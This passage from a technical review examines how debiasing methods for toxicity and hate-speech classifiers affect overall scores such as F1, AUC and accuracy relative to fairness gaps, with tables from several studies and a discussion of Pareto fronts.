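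Zhou and colleagues warn that F1 on this test set is not fully reliable, because a model can score well by exploiting the label bias. The 0.7-point loss in F1 corresponds roughly to missing 60 more of the 12,893 test tweets. Relabeling changed 1.1% of the labels in the whole dataset, and the same share of the test set would be about 140 tweets. Disputed labels could therefore account for the entire loss, but Zhou and colleagues did not relabel the test set, so this is untested. They present the method as a proof of concept and advise against using it on real platforms, since GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and can itself produce toxic text.

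### Who decides which labels are wrong

This reasoning assumes that some labels are mistakes, and critics can ask by what standard. In most datasets, the raters' judgments are the only definition of toxicity available. If researchers can call labels wrong whenever a debiased model disagrees with them, they can explain away any drop in performance, and Dutta and colleagues' theorem guarantees that suitable ideal data will always exist.

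Some labeling errors are failures of comprehension. A rater who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult has misunderstood the sentence, whatever one's view of toxicity. Zhou and colleagues' translation test also requires no theory of toxicity, only agreement that two sentences mean the same thing. The test cannot settle disputes about the word itself, and Zhou and colleagues note that it does not work for swapped identity words, because the swap changes the meaning.

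Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as raters. The other remedy is to tell existing raters who wrote a post. Garg and colleagues warn that this information can trigger raters' prejudices, though it can also help them recognise harmless uses of a slur.

People who fully understand a post can still disagree about whether it is offensive. In Sap and colleagues' study, uninformed workers said the tweet might offend someone in 42.5% of the AAE ratings, and that it offended them personally in 26.9%. A dataset could reasonably be built on either question, but the two would give different base rates. Gupta and colleagues object that majority voting removes such differences, and one response is to use scoring methods that keep the disagreement.

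Comparing two classifiers may not require a complete standard. In the worked example, the two disagree on only 40 of 10,000 posts. AAE speakers could judge those 40 without knowing which classifier flagged them. If they found 27 or more harmless, the debiased classifier would have the higher F1, and if they found fewer, the original would.

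## What debiasing experiments did to both kinds of score

In the published experiments, debiasing usually changed a classifier's AUC, F1 or accuracy by only a point or two, sometimes upwards, while some gaps between groups closed almost entirely and others widened. The result depended on whether the method added training data, rewrote it, penalised certain behaviours during training, reweighted the examples or reworded a prompt. Nearly all of these experiments scored classifiers against the raters' labels, so bias in those labels may explain part of any loss.

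### Adding harmless examples

An identity word signals toxicity when a dataset has too few harmless comments that use it, so the obvious fix is to add some. Dixon and colleagues checked 51 identity terms to find those that appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. For each of these, they added harmless text containing the term until the toxic share of comments using it matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because their networks were sensitive to length.

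The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed were not toxic. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages to 127,820 comments, an increase of 3.6%. To test whether any extra text would have the same effect, they also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | FPED | FNED |
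|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| Plus random article text | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Plus harmless text with identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

AUC on ordinary comments fell by 0.001, less than in the control. FPED fell by 29% and FNED by 16%. The control did slightly worse than the original on every measure, so these reductions came from the identity terms in the new text. Much of the bias remained, though. If the sums cover all ten training runs of each model, the average gap in FPR fell from about 0.15 per term to about 0.10.

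The steady AUC is weaker evidence than it looks. If "gay" was as common in the 31,866 test comments as in the dataset overall, about 160 of them contained it, so a model could completely change how it treats the word and barely affect the overall AUC. The template sentences are better for detecting such a change, but they are short and artificial, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on real comments.

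Adding data also failed for an earlier misogyny classifier, whose developers had added harmless tweets to its training set. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* includes its results. F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.716 to 0.694, and average Subgroup AUC on template sentences stayed at chance, going from 0.498 to 0.503.

### Swapping identity words

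Developers can also rewrite their existing data through gender swapping. They copy each training post, swap the male and female words ("he" for "she", "man" for "woman") and keep the label. Male and female words then appear equally often with each label, so a word's gender no longer predicts the label.

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) tested this on 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. The dataset's builders had searched for terms such as "feminazi", and models trained on the dataset classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. The paper also tested two other remedies. One replaced the standard word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, with a version from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. The other trained the network on 60,000 less biased tweets from the Founta dataset before training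 it on the original 18,000.

For the fairness test, Park and colleagues generated 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in the gender word. With equal numbers of male and female sentences, FPED is the difference between the two FPRs. They trained three kinds of network ten times each. The figures below are averages for one kind, a recurrent network that reads a post word by word.

| Method | AUC, sexist tweets | AUC, template sentences | FPED | FNED |
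|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Swapping and debiased vectors | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| All three remedies | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

Swapping cut both gaps by about 85% and reduced AUC by 0.008. Debiased vectors did little alone. Every remedy and combination lowered AUC on the original tweets in all three networks, by up to 0.035.

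In the fourth row, both gaps almost vanish for a loss of 0.014, but the AUC on the template sentences is only 0.667. The model still struggled to tell abusive sentences from harmless ones, about equally for both genders. The last row has the largest loss on the original tweets and by far the best separation of abusive from harmless templates. Park and colleagues suspected that the remedies lower AUC because they sometimes keep a model from using important, unbiased features. They also suggested that training on the larger dataset first could have lowered AUC the most because the two tasks don't match, since that dataset covers abuse in general rather than sexism.

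Swapping probably lowers classification scores more than adding harmless text does because it changes what the labels mean. A swapped copy of a sexist tweet about women is an insult to men that still carries the label "sexist". The choice of dataset mattered more than any remedy. Without debiasing, networks that started from standard word vectors and trained only on the Founta tweets had an FPED between 0.001 and 0.037 and an AUC of at least 0.995 on the template sentences.

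### Training a model to use context

Deleting or swapping words changes the data. Developers can instead leave the data alone and change the training loss.

The best-known method of this kind is the penalty on identity words from *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Its explanation algorithm takes an identity word in a post, say "muslim", and has a language model fill in the surrounding words many times with plausible alternatives. For each version it computes the hate score with the word present and with the word blanked out. The average difference, φ, measures what the word adds by itself, whatever its neighbours. The training loss becomes

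cross-entropy + α Σ φ(*w*)²,

summed over the identity words *w* in the post, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Pushing φ towards zero leaves the model free to react to "muslim" in combination with particular other words.

The researchers applied the penalty to BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. They trained it on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, of which 2,027 were hateful. To measure fairness, they ran the model on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention social groups and counted how many it labeled hateful. Each row gives the average of ten runs.

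| Training on Gab posts | Recall | F1 | FPR on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 66.8% | 0.679 | 22.2% |
| Identity words deleted | 60.1% | 0.634 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 0.695 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 0.667 | 9.9% |

Deleting the words halved the FPR but lowered F1 by 4.5 points, mostly because the model missed more hate speech. The strong penalty gave the same FPR but lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, and the weak one improved both scores. F1 changes of a point or two are smaller than the standard deviation of the unchanged model's F1 across runs, 3.1 points. On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the penalty changed F1 by half a point or less. On news articles, the FPR fell from 7.7% to 6.1% with the weak penalty and 4.6% with the strong one.

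The *Reproducibility Report*, an independent team's rerun, only partly matched these results. On Gab data, the weak penalty raised F1 from 0.601 to 0.642 and lowered the FPR on news articles from 29.5% to 25.4%. All the scores were worse than the originals, but they changed in the same direction. On Stormfront, the strong penalty barely changed F1 (0.565 and 0.569) and slightly raised the FPR, from 8.1% to 9.1%, so the rerun did not reproduce the fairness gain.

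The penalty also needs a list of identity words, and a list can omit the ones that matter. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* avoids lists by changing how the model weights the words in a post. At each of its twelve layers, BERT builds a new representation of each word as a weighted average over all the words in the post. The entropy of these weights, called attention, is −Σ *a* log *a*. It is low when the weights fall mostly on one word and high when they are spread over the whole post. The method subtracts α times the total entropy from the training loss, so the loss is lower when each word's representation draws on more of the post.

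On 4,000 English tweets labelled for misogyny, this raised F1 on the hateful class from 0.702 to 0.708 and average BPSN AUC from 0.666 to 0.752. On the same data, the word-list penalty raised BPSN AUC slightly more, to 0.766, but reduced F1 to 0.605. When the researchers removed "woman" and "women" from the list, F1 fell further, to 0.437, and BPSN AUC lost most of its gain, falling to 0.674.

The results on two other datasets in the same paper are weaker than they look. On Italian tweets, F1 rose from 0.836 to 0.847, but average Subgroup AUC on the template sentences went from 0.473 to 0.486. Both AUCs are below chance, so neither model could tell misogynistic templates from harmless ones. On the other dataset, F1 rose from 0.701 to 0.919, the largest gain of any experiment described here. But 88% of those test tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of about 0.94.

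The fairness figures have a flaw too. On both misogyny datasets, every model's average BPSN AUC is identical to its average BNSP AUC, because the scores are averaged over terms on a balanced set of templates. When a toxic sentence contains one term and a harmless sentence contains another, the pair counts towards BNSP for the first term and BPSN for the second. Averaged over all terms, both measures cover exactly the same pairs, so the averages can't show whether a classifier over-flags some terms or misses attacks that use others.

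### Training against an adversary

The methods so far deal with words about target groups. When the bias is against a post's author, the unwanted signal is a whole dialect, which no word list can capture. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove a network's information about whether a tweet was in AAE.

Their model has three parts. An encoder turns the tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the toxicity label from those numbers, and an adversary tries to predict the dialect from the same numbers. The team first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. Then they alternated. In one step the adversary learned to recognise AAE, and in the other the encoder learned to leave the adversary guessing while the classifier tried to keep its predictions right. The loss in the second step was

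α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's prediction from 0.5).

With α set to 0.05, almost all the weight lay on fooling the adversary.

On the Founta tweets, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3% and F1, averaged over the classes, rose from 0.662 to 0.668. The share of harmless AAE tweets that the model classified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On a separate sample of 20,000 tweets from users whose language a dialect model associated with African Americans, the share classified as abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Those tweets were unlabelled, so Xia and colleagues assumed that all of them were harmless.

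The method failed on the Davidson tweets, where the FPR on AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7%, and F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.761. Raters had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise in FPR amounts to about two tweets. But the FPR on the sample of 20,000 also rose, from 23.7% to 24.3%, so the small number of harmless AAE tweets in the test set doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

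The training records suggest that the method has limits. The adversary became only 2 to 10 points worse at recognising AAE, so the encoder kept much of the dialect signal. Checkpoints with a lower FPR often had lower accuracy, and accuracy dropped sharply after six to eight rounds of adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues later also found that training a model to ignore dialect did much less for AAE tweets than correcting the labels.

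### Giving rare groups more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can perform poorly on groups with few comments. Surana compared two ways of giving these groups more weight. The experiments used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, with 160,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. Each combination of identity and label, such as harmless comments about Muslims, formed one group.

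Reweighting gives each comment a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, up to a cap of 50. Without the cap, toxic and harmless comments would have equal total weight, both among comments about an identity and among background comments, so the identity would no longer predict the label.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the group weights during training. After each batch of comments, it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), so the groups on which the model does worst gain weight. Surana chose a small η of 0.001 to keep training stable. This left 83% of the weight on the background, so the experiment tested a mild form of the method.

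| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BPSN AUC, gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 |
| BNSP AUC, white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| BNSP AUC, women | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Calibration gap, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
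| Calibration gap, white people | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |

Reweighting and Group DRO both raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities. Both lowered BNSP AUC for all four identities that had enough toxic comments to measure it, and BNSP has the greater weight in overall AUC. Overall AUC fell by 0.008 to 0.019 with reweighting and by 0.007 to 0.016 with Group DRO (95% confidence intervals).

Reweighting made the ranking of comments fairer, but it did not make errors fairer for every group at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The difference in error rate between the subgroup and the background widened for comments about white people, black people, women and men, and narrowed for comments about Muslims, Christians, and gay and lesbian people.

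Both methods worsened calibration. For all eight identities, reweighting widened the difference between the subgroup's calibration gap and the background's. Group DRO nearly removed that difference, but mainly because its scores became unreliable for everyone. The calibration gap for comments about white people rose from 0.087 to 0.135, and the gap for the background rose twelvefold. Closing a gap between groups this way, by making results worse for the better-served group without helping the other, is called levelling down.

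Both methods also produced a new kind of error. The ordinary model scored no harmless comments about white, Muslim, or gay and lesbian people above 0.99. The reweighted model scored 3.8%, 2.5% and 4.3% of them above 0.99, respectively. One example was "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", whose score rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that automatically deletes only comments scoring above 0.99 would have deleted none of these comments before the debiasing. The percentages rest on very few comments, though. The 4.3% appears to be 4 comments out of 94, and the 3.8% appears to be 7 out of 183.

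Some sites let the model classify the clear cases and send the rest to moderators. The ordinary model's overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when it classified only the 70% of comments it was most confident about. With Group DRO, the error rate on the comments the model classified rose as more of the others went to moderators. On comments about white people, all three models had an error rate of at least 14% on the comments they classified, however many went to moderators.

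Surana's results come from one small model, and the test groups range from 83 comments (about Jewish people) to 566 (about women). The confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

### The same methods side by side

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because each used its own data and fairness measure. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested several debiasing methods on the same two sets of comments, one from Civil Comments and one from a 2019 Jigsaw competition that drew on the same archive. They trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on 8,000 comments about race, 8,000 about gender and 6,300 about religion.

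Their overall score was accuracy, not F1 or AUC. For fairness they used the differences between groups in accuracy, FPR and FNR, along with individual unfairness, the average change in the model's probability for its prediction when the identity word in a comment changes. For BERT on comments about black and white people in Civil Comments, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | FPR gap (points) | FNR gap (points) | Individual unfairness |
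|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.17 |
| Word swapping | 76.8% | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.50 |
| Equal numbers per group | 79.3% | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3.79 |
| Equal numbers per group and label | 78.0% | 2.4 | 10.6 | 4.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.2% | 1.0 | 11.7 | 2.95 |

No method improved every fairness measure. Word swapping reduced individual unfairness by 84%, and it was the only method that reduced it for every BERT and RoBERTa model on both datasets. It also lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons on Civil Comments, by up to 1.75 points. Meanwhile, the gap in false positive rate between comments about black and white people grew from half a point to almost six points. A model that treats "black" and "white" as interchangeable can still make more mistakes on comments about one group, because those comments differ in other ways, such as subject and vocabulary.

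The attention-entropy method did less well here than in its original tests. It reduced individual unfairness in one sixth of the comparisons on Civil Comments and half of those on Jigsaw. Across all methods, debiasing preserved accuracy in 49% of comparisons on Civil Comments and 40% on Jigsaw.

Wang and colleagues also penalised models for relying on identity words, using several algorithms to estimate that reliance. They chose the penalty strength that gave the best harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data. Most versions reduced the difference in FNR between groups with little or no loss of accuracy, and the combined score almost always matched or beat that of the older methods. Earlier researchers had tuned the penalty for accuracy alone and found it less useful, which suggests that some of the disagreement about this method comes from differences in tuning.

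### Changing the prompt

A large language model can classify posts without training on hate speech data if the developer describes the task in a prompt. Debiasing can then mean adding a sentence to that prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by telling it not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race, gender or religion.

On Civil Comments, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.4% for race, stayed at 79.8% for gender, and rose from 77.5% to 80.5% for religion. Individual unfairness fell in all three cases. The disparity in false positive rate between religions fell from 21.1 points to 4.7, but the disparity in accuracy grew from 17.4 points to 19.3. A different prompt, which asked the model to imagine a world without bias, raised accuracy slightly more but increased individual unfairness for race and gender.

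These gains came from a low starting point, and Qwen3-4B was still well behind BERT, which reached 78.4%, 88.1% and 85.9% after training on the same kind of comments. On the Jigsaw data, where the plain prompt did worse, the fairness instruction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 11 to 12 points. The instruction may have made the model flag fewer comments, which helps accuracy when most comments are harmless and the model flags too many. That is a guess, because the published figures give only the differences between groups' FPRs, not the FPRs themselves.

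*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found direct evidence of such a shift in 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that it expressed pride or solidarity. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, gives the probability that a post violates a written policy. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

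Reclaimed use is the positive class for F1 here, so leaving posts up tends to raise the score. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, and a program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74, higher than the improved ShieldGemma. More explicit definitions also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang found only slight agreement between any of the systems and the community's judgement, and agreement was lowest for the n-word.

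Newer models start from much higher overall scores, which leaves little room for a prompt to change them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models from Chinese companies on *HateCheck*. All four scored at least 0.953 on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless posts left up. The test repeats 325 hateful sentences for each of seven groups, changing only the identity, so the researchers could compare a model's misses on otherwise identical wording. Hy4 Preview missed attacks on women 8.3 points more often than the same attacks on other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

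In many of the missed cases, the models' output described the sentence as personal dislike or as being about one individual. The models classified the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. Wang and Song then added *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. It does not mention immigrants, and one model missed more attacks on them after the change.

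Fixing either problem would barely change overall accuracy. An excess of 8.3 points on 325 sentences is about 27 missed attacks. The whole test has at least 2,275 hateful sentences, so catching all 27 would raise recall by at most 1.2 points and balanced accuracy by at most 0.6.

Prompts can also give the model an identity. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports that language models labeling posts while playing a member of the targeted group were generally more accurate but had a higher FPR, whereas models playing outsiders had a higher FNR. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports gains in both accuracy and fairness from a moderation system built around community consultation. But the paper measures fairness as the balance between catching hateful posts and sparing harmless ones, so the gain does not show that the system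 treats different groups more equally.

### Which designs lost overall score

The table gives the main results, with each score before and after debiasing.

| Method | Study | Data and model | Overall score | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text added | Dixon and colleagues | Wikipedia comments, convolutional network | AUC 0.960 → 0.959 | FPED 74.13 → 52.94 |
| Gender swapping | Park and colleagues | Sexist tweets, recurrent network | AUC 0.887 → 0.879 | FPED 0.254 → 0.040 |
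| Identity words deleted | *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* | Gab, BERT | F1 0.679 → 0.634 | FPR on news 22.2% → 10.2% |
| Weak penalty on identity words | *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* | Gab, BERT | F1 0.679 → 0.695 | FPR on news 22.2% → 16.8% |
| Strong penalty on identity words | *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* | Gab, BERT | F1 0.679 → 0.667 | FPR on news 22.2% → 9.9% |
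| Attention entropy | *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* | English misogyny tweets, BERT | F1 0.702 → 0.708 | BPSN AUC 0.666 → 0.752 |
| Adversary | Xia and colleagues | Founta tweets, recurrent network | Accuracy 81.2% → 80.3%; F1 0.662 → 0.668 | FPR on AAE 20.9% → 17.7% |
| Adversary | Xia and colleagues | Davidson tweets, recurrent network | Accuracy 91.9% → 90.7%; F1 0.752 → 0.761 | FPR on AAE 38.3% → 42.6% |
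| Reweighting | Surana | Civil Comments, DistilBERT | AUC 0.940 → 0.926 | BPSN AUC (white) 0.780 → 0.884; BNSP AUC 0.948 → 0.830 |
| Group DRO | Surana | Civil Comments, DistilBERT | AUC 0.940 → 0.928 | BPSN AUC (white) 0.780 → 0.866; BNSP AUC 0.948 → 0.855 |
| Word swapping | Wang and colleagues | Civil Comments (race), BERT | Accuracy 78.4% → 76.8% | Individual unfairness 3.17 → 0.50; FPR gap 0.5 → 5.9 points |
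| Fairness instruction | Wang and colleagues | Civil Comments (race), Qwen3-4B | Accuracy 69.6% → 70.4% | Individual unfairness 2.55 → 2.02; FPR gap 7.1 → 4.3 points |
| Policy amendment | Chance and Chang | Reclaimed slurs, ShieldGemma | F1 0.45 → 0.64 | Violation probability −0.13 (reclaimed), −0.06 (derogatory) |

Deleting identity words, swapping them and reweighting the groups consistently lowered overall scores, with losses ranging from under one point to 4.5 points. These methods weaken the whole link between an identity and the label, including the part that helped the model find real attacks.

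Methods that gave the model more to learn from, or pushed it to use more of the sentence, mostly kept the overall score within a point or two and sometimes raised it. Examples are a small amount of targeted harmless text, a weak penalty on identity words, and attention entropy. The strength of the method mattered as much as its type. On the Gab posts, the same penalty raised F1 at one setting and lowered it at another. Prompts raised accuracy mainly for models that started with a poor overall score.

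The evidence that debiasing lowers classification performance is stronger than the evidence that it improves fairness scores. Park and colleagues found a lower AUC in all 18 combinations of network and debiasing method, word swapping lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons on Civil Comments, and the confidence intervals for the losses from reweighting and Group DRO exclude zero. Most of the fairness gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. Another team reproduced the best-known gain, from the penalty on identity words, on only one of two datasets.

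## Telling an unavoidable trade-off from an avoidable loss

A drop in F1 after debiasing is unavoidable only if no other available classifier is equally fair and has a higher F1. On the Gab posts, deleting identity words cost about three more points of F1 than strongly penalising them, for almost the same FPR on news articles, so those three points bought no extra fairness. (Three points is also roughly the variation between training runs, so the comparison is suggestive only.)

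### Classifiers that give up F1 for nothing

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of classifiers that no other available classifier dominates. Along the front, a developer can improve one score only by worsening the other.

This example compares five versions of the running classifier on F1 and on the FPR gap between subgroup and background. Versions A to D treat background comments identically, with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 4%. Version E lowers the background threshold until the background FPR is also 20%, which raises background recall to 96%.

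| Version | Subgroup FPR | Subgroup recall | F1 | FPR gap (points) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Original | 20% | 90% | 0.697 | 16 | none |
| B. Slightly higher subgroup threshold | 10% | 76% | 0.696 | 6 | none |
| C. Much higher subgroup threshold | 4% | 54% | 0.679 | 0 | none |
| D. Identity words deleted | 12% | 62% | 0.678 | 8 | B and C |
| E. Lower background threshold | 20% | 90% | 0.447 | 0 | C |

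A, B and C form the front. Version D halves the gap and loses 1.9 points of F1, but B closes more of the gap and loses only 0.2 points, so about nine-tenths of D's loss was avoidable. If a paper compares D only with the original, the whole loss looks like an ordinary trade-off.

The front depends on which classifiers the developer has tried. The version that made better use of context, with an F1 of 0.708 and no FPR gap, would dominate all five. The front also depends on which scores the developer counts. If the FNR gap becomes a third score, E returns to the front, because its gap is 6 points and C's is 26. Every added score makes it harder for one classifier to dominate another, so a team that reports many fairness measures can nearly always find one to justify its model.

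### Tracing a front by weighting two objectives

To trace a front, a developer combines the two objectives into one number, finds the classifier that does best on it, then changes the weights and repeats. For the five versions, the combined number could be

α × F1 − (1 − α) × gap,

with the gap as a fraction and α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only F1 matters and A wins. At α = 0.9, A gets 0.611, B gets 0.620 and C gets 0.612, so B wins. At α = 0.5, C wins with 0.340. More precisely, A wins when α is above 0.98, B when it is between 0.79 and 0.98, and C when it is below 0.79. D never wins. At α = 0, C and E tie, because only the gap counts and both have closed it.

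The value of α has no meaning of its own. Here, a weight of 0.5 already leads the developer to choose a zero gap, although it sounds like an even balance.

A weighted sum can also miss parts of the front. Suppose a sixth version had an F1 of 0.685 and a gap of 3 points. None of the other versions dominates it, but no value of α selects it, because it falls below the straight line between B and C.

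Training a neural network adjusts its weights in tiny steps, but F1 and accuracy stay the same until a post crosses the classification threshold, then jump. Developers therefore replace both objectives with smooth losses, and they normally have to train the model again for each value of α.

### A front for toxic language

Gupta and colleagues traced fronts of this kind for toxicity classifiers, using the gap in accuracy between two groups as their fairness measure. Their Group Accuracy Parity (GAP) loss is

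GAP = [WCE(group 1) − WCE(group 0)]²,

where WCE is the cross-entropy loss with extra weight on the rarer label. The GAP loss is zero when the model's average loss is the same for both groups. Training then minimises

α × WCE + (1 − α) × GAP.

A hypernetwork, a second network that learns to produce the classifier's weights for any α, removed the need for a separate run for each α. It took about 260 minutes, while five separate BERT runs would have taken about 500.

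They tested the method on the Davidson tweets, grouped by dialect, and on Civil Comments, where the groups are comments about women and the somewhat fewer comments about men. They compared the GAP loss with a class-wise loss, which pushes each group's loss on each label towards the overall loss for that label, and with the adversary that Xia and colleagues introduced. The table shows results for BERT after training for fairness alone.

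| Training | Overall accuracy | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Davidson tweets** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 88.84% | 90.35% | 84.47% | 5.88 | 0.71 |
| GAP loss | 87.32% | 87.35% | 87.26% | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Class-wise loss | 87.57% | 87.82% | 86.87% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Adversary | 86.27% | 86.88% | 84.52% | 2.36 | 0.61 |
| **Civil Comments** | | | | | |
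| Ordinary | 84.68% | 86.41% | 82.49% | 3.88 | 0.65 |
| GAP loss | 84.38% | 84.51% | 84.23% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Class-wise loss | 84.43% | 85.23% | 83.41% | 1.82 | 0.58 |
| Adversary | 83.61% | 84.17% | 82.91% | 1.26 | 0.55 |

On both datasets, the GAP loss dominates the adversary in accuracy and gap, so the adversary's extra loss of accuracy was avoidable. Neither the GAP loss nor the class-wise loss dominates the other.

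The settings in between show how the price of fairness changes on the Davidson tweets.

| α | GAP loss: gap | GAP loss: accuracy | Class-wise loss: gap | Class-wise loss: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 88.9% | 5.9 | 88.9% |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 88.5% | 5.0 | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 88.1% | 3.7 | 88.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 87.7% | 2.4 | 87.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 87.3% | 0.9 | 87.6% |

With the GAP loss, accuracy falls by about 0.24 points for each point of gap closed in the first step, and by about 0.36 in the last. Theory predicts that the accuracy lost per point will rise in this way, though these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

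Gupta and colleagues conclude that the GAP loss gives the best trade-off at every α. But α means something different for each loss, so a comparison at equal α confuses how good a method's front is with how far along it the developer has moved. At equal gaps, the two methods' accuracies differ by about 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs, so their fronts for accuracy are nearly the same. The GAP loss does have a higher F1 at comparable gaps, by one to three points.

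Accuracy also misses most of the drop in performance. On Civil Comments, the GAP loss lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and F1 by 7. (The paper doesn't specify which version of F1 it reports. On the Davidson tweets it can't be F1 on the toxic class, which would be at least 0.93 at the accuracy reported there.) About 14% of the Civil Comments sample is toxic, so a program that flags nothing would have an accuracy of about 85.7% and a gap of about 1.3 points. It would dominate the ordinary BERT model on those two scores. A front drawn with accuracy on one axis can therefore rank a useless classifier above a working one.

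Equal accuracy can also conflict with equal error rates, because a group's accuracy depends on its base rate as well as its error rates. The context-reading version of the running classifier has the same recall and FPR in both groups, but its accuracy is 91.2% on the subgroup and 94.9% on the background. Training it for equal accuracy would push it away from equalised odds. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025) prove in *Fairly Accurate* that the two conditions are incompatible in realistic cases where base rates differ.

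Gupta and colleagues take the raters' labels as given, so on the Davidson tweets a smaller gap mostly means more flags on AAE tweets. *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, used a different split of the data and reported FPRs, which show the size of this effect. On AAE tweets, going from α = 1 to α = 0 raised BERT's accuracy from 88.1% to 91.5% and cut its FPR from 13.3% to 8.8%. However, raters had called only 302 of the 9,027 AAE tweets harmless, so the lower FPR accounts for only about 0.15 points of the accuracy gain. Nearly all the rest must have come from flagging more AAE tweets that raters had called toxic.

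These fronts also come from a restricted model. Gupta and colleagues froze BERT's internal layers and trained only the final one, so the classifier couldn't learn new representations of tweets. Training the internal layers too might produce a better front.

### Separate thresholds on a strong model

A much simpler way to trace a Pareto front is to train one good classifier and give each group its own threshold. Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared this with more elaborate methods in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, training about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, most of them from the US census.

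Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers often gave the rival method a better underlying model, and they usually set thresholds for exactly equal error rates while allowing the rival some difference between groups. To correct the first error, Cruz and Hardt undid each fairness method by choosing the group thresholds that maximised the trained model's accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy showed how good the model's scores were. They then reset the group thresholds of the most accurate model to minimise errors while keeping the largest difference in FPR or recall between any two groups below a limit *r*. Repeating this for many values of *r* gave the front.

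On every dataset, the front from that single model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. But on three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, apparently because it had found better scores.

Cruz and Hardt argue that adjusting thresholds is close to optimal when a model's scores are close to the best possible, which is plausible for census tables, but they did not test text. The scores of toxicity classifiers that rely on identity words are far from the best possible, and a threshold can't change the order of comments within a group, which is why version C misses so many toxic ones. The advice would still hold if modified to improving how the model handles context first and adjusting thresholds afterwards.

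Some text debiasing may do no more than group thresholds would. Surana's reweighting, which mostly moved identity comments down the ranking, may be an example. Comparing it with group thresholds would show whether the retraining achieved anything more.

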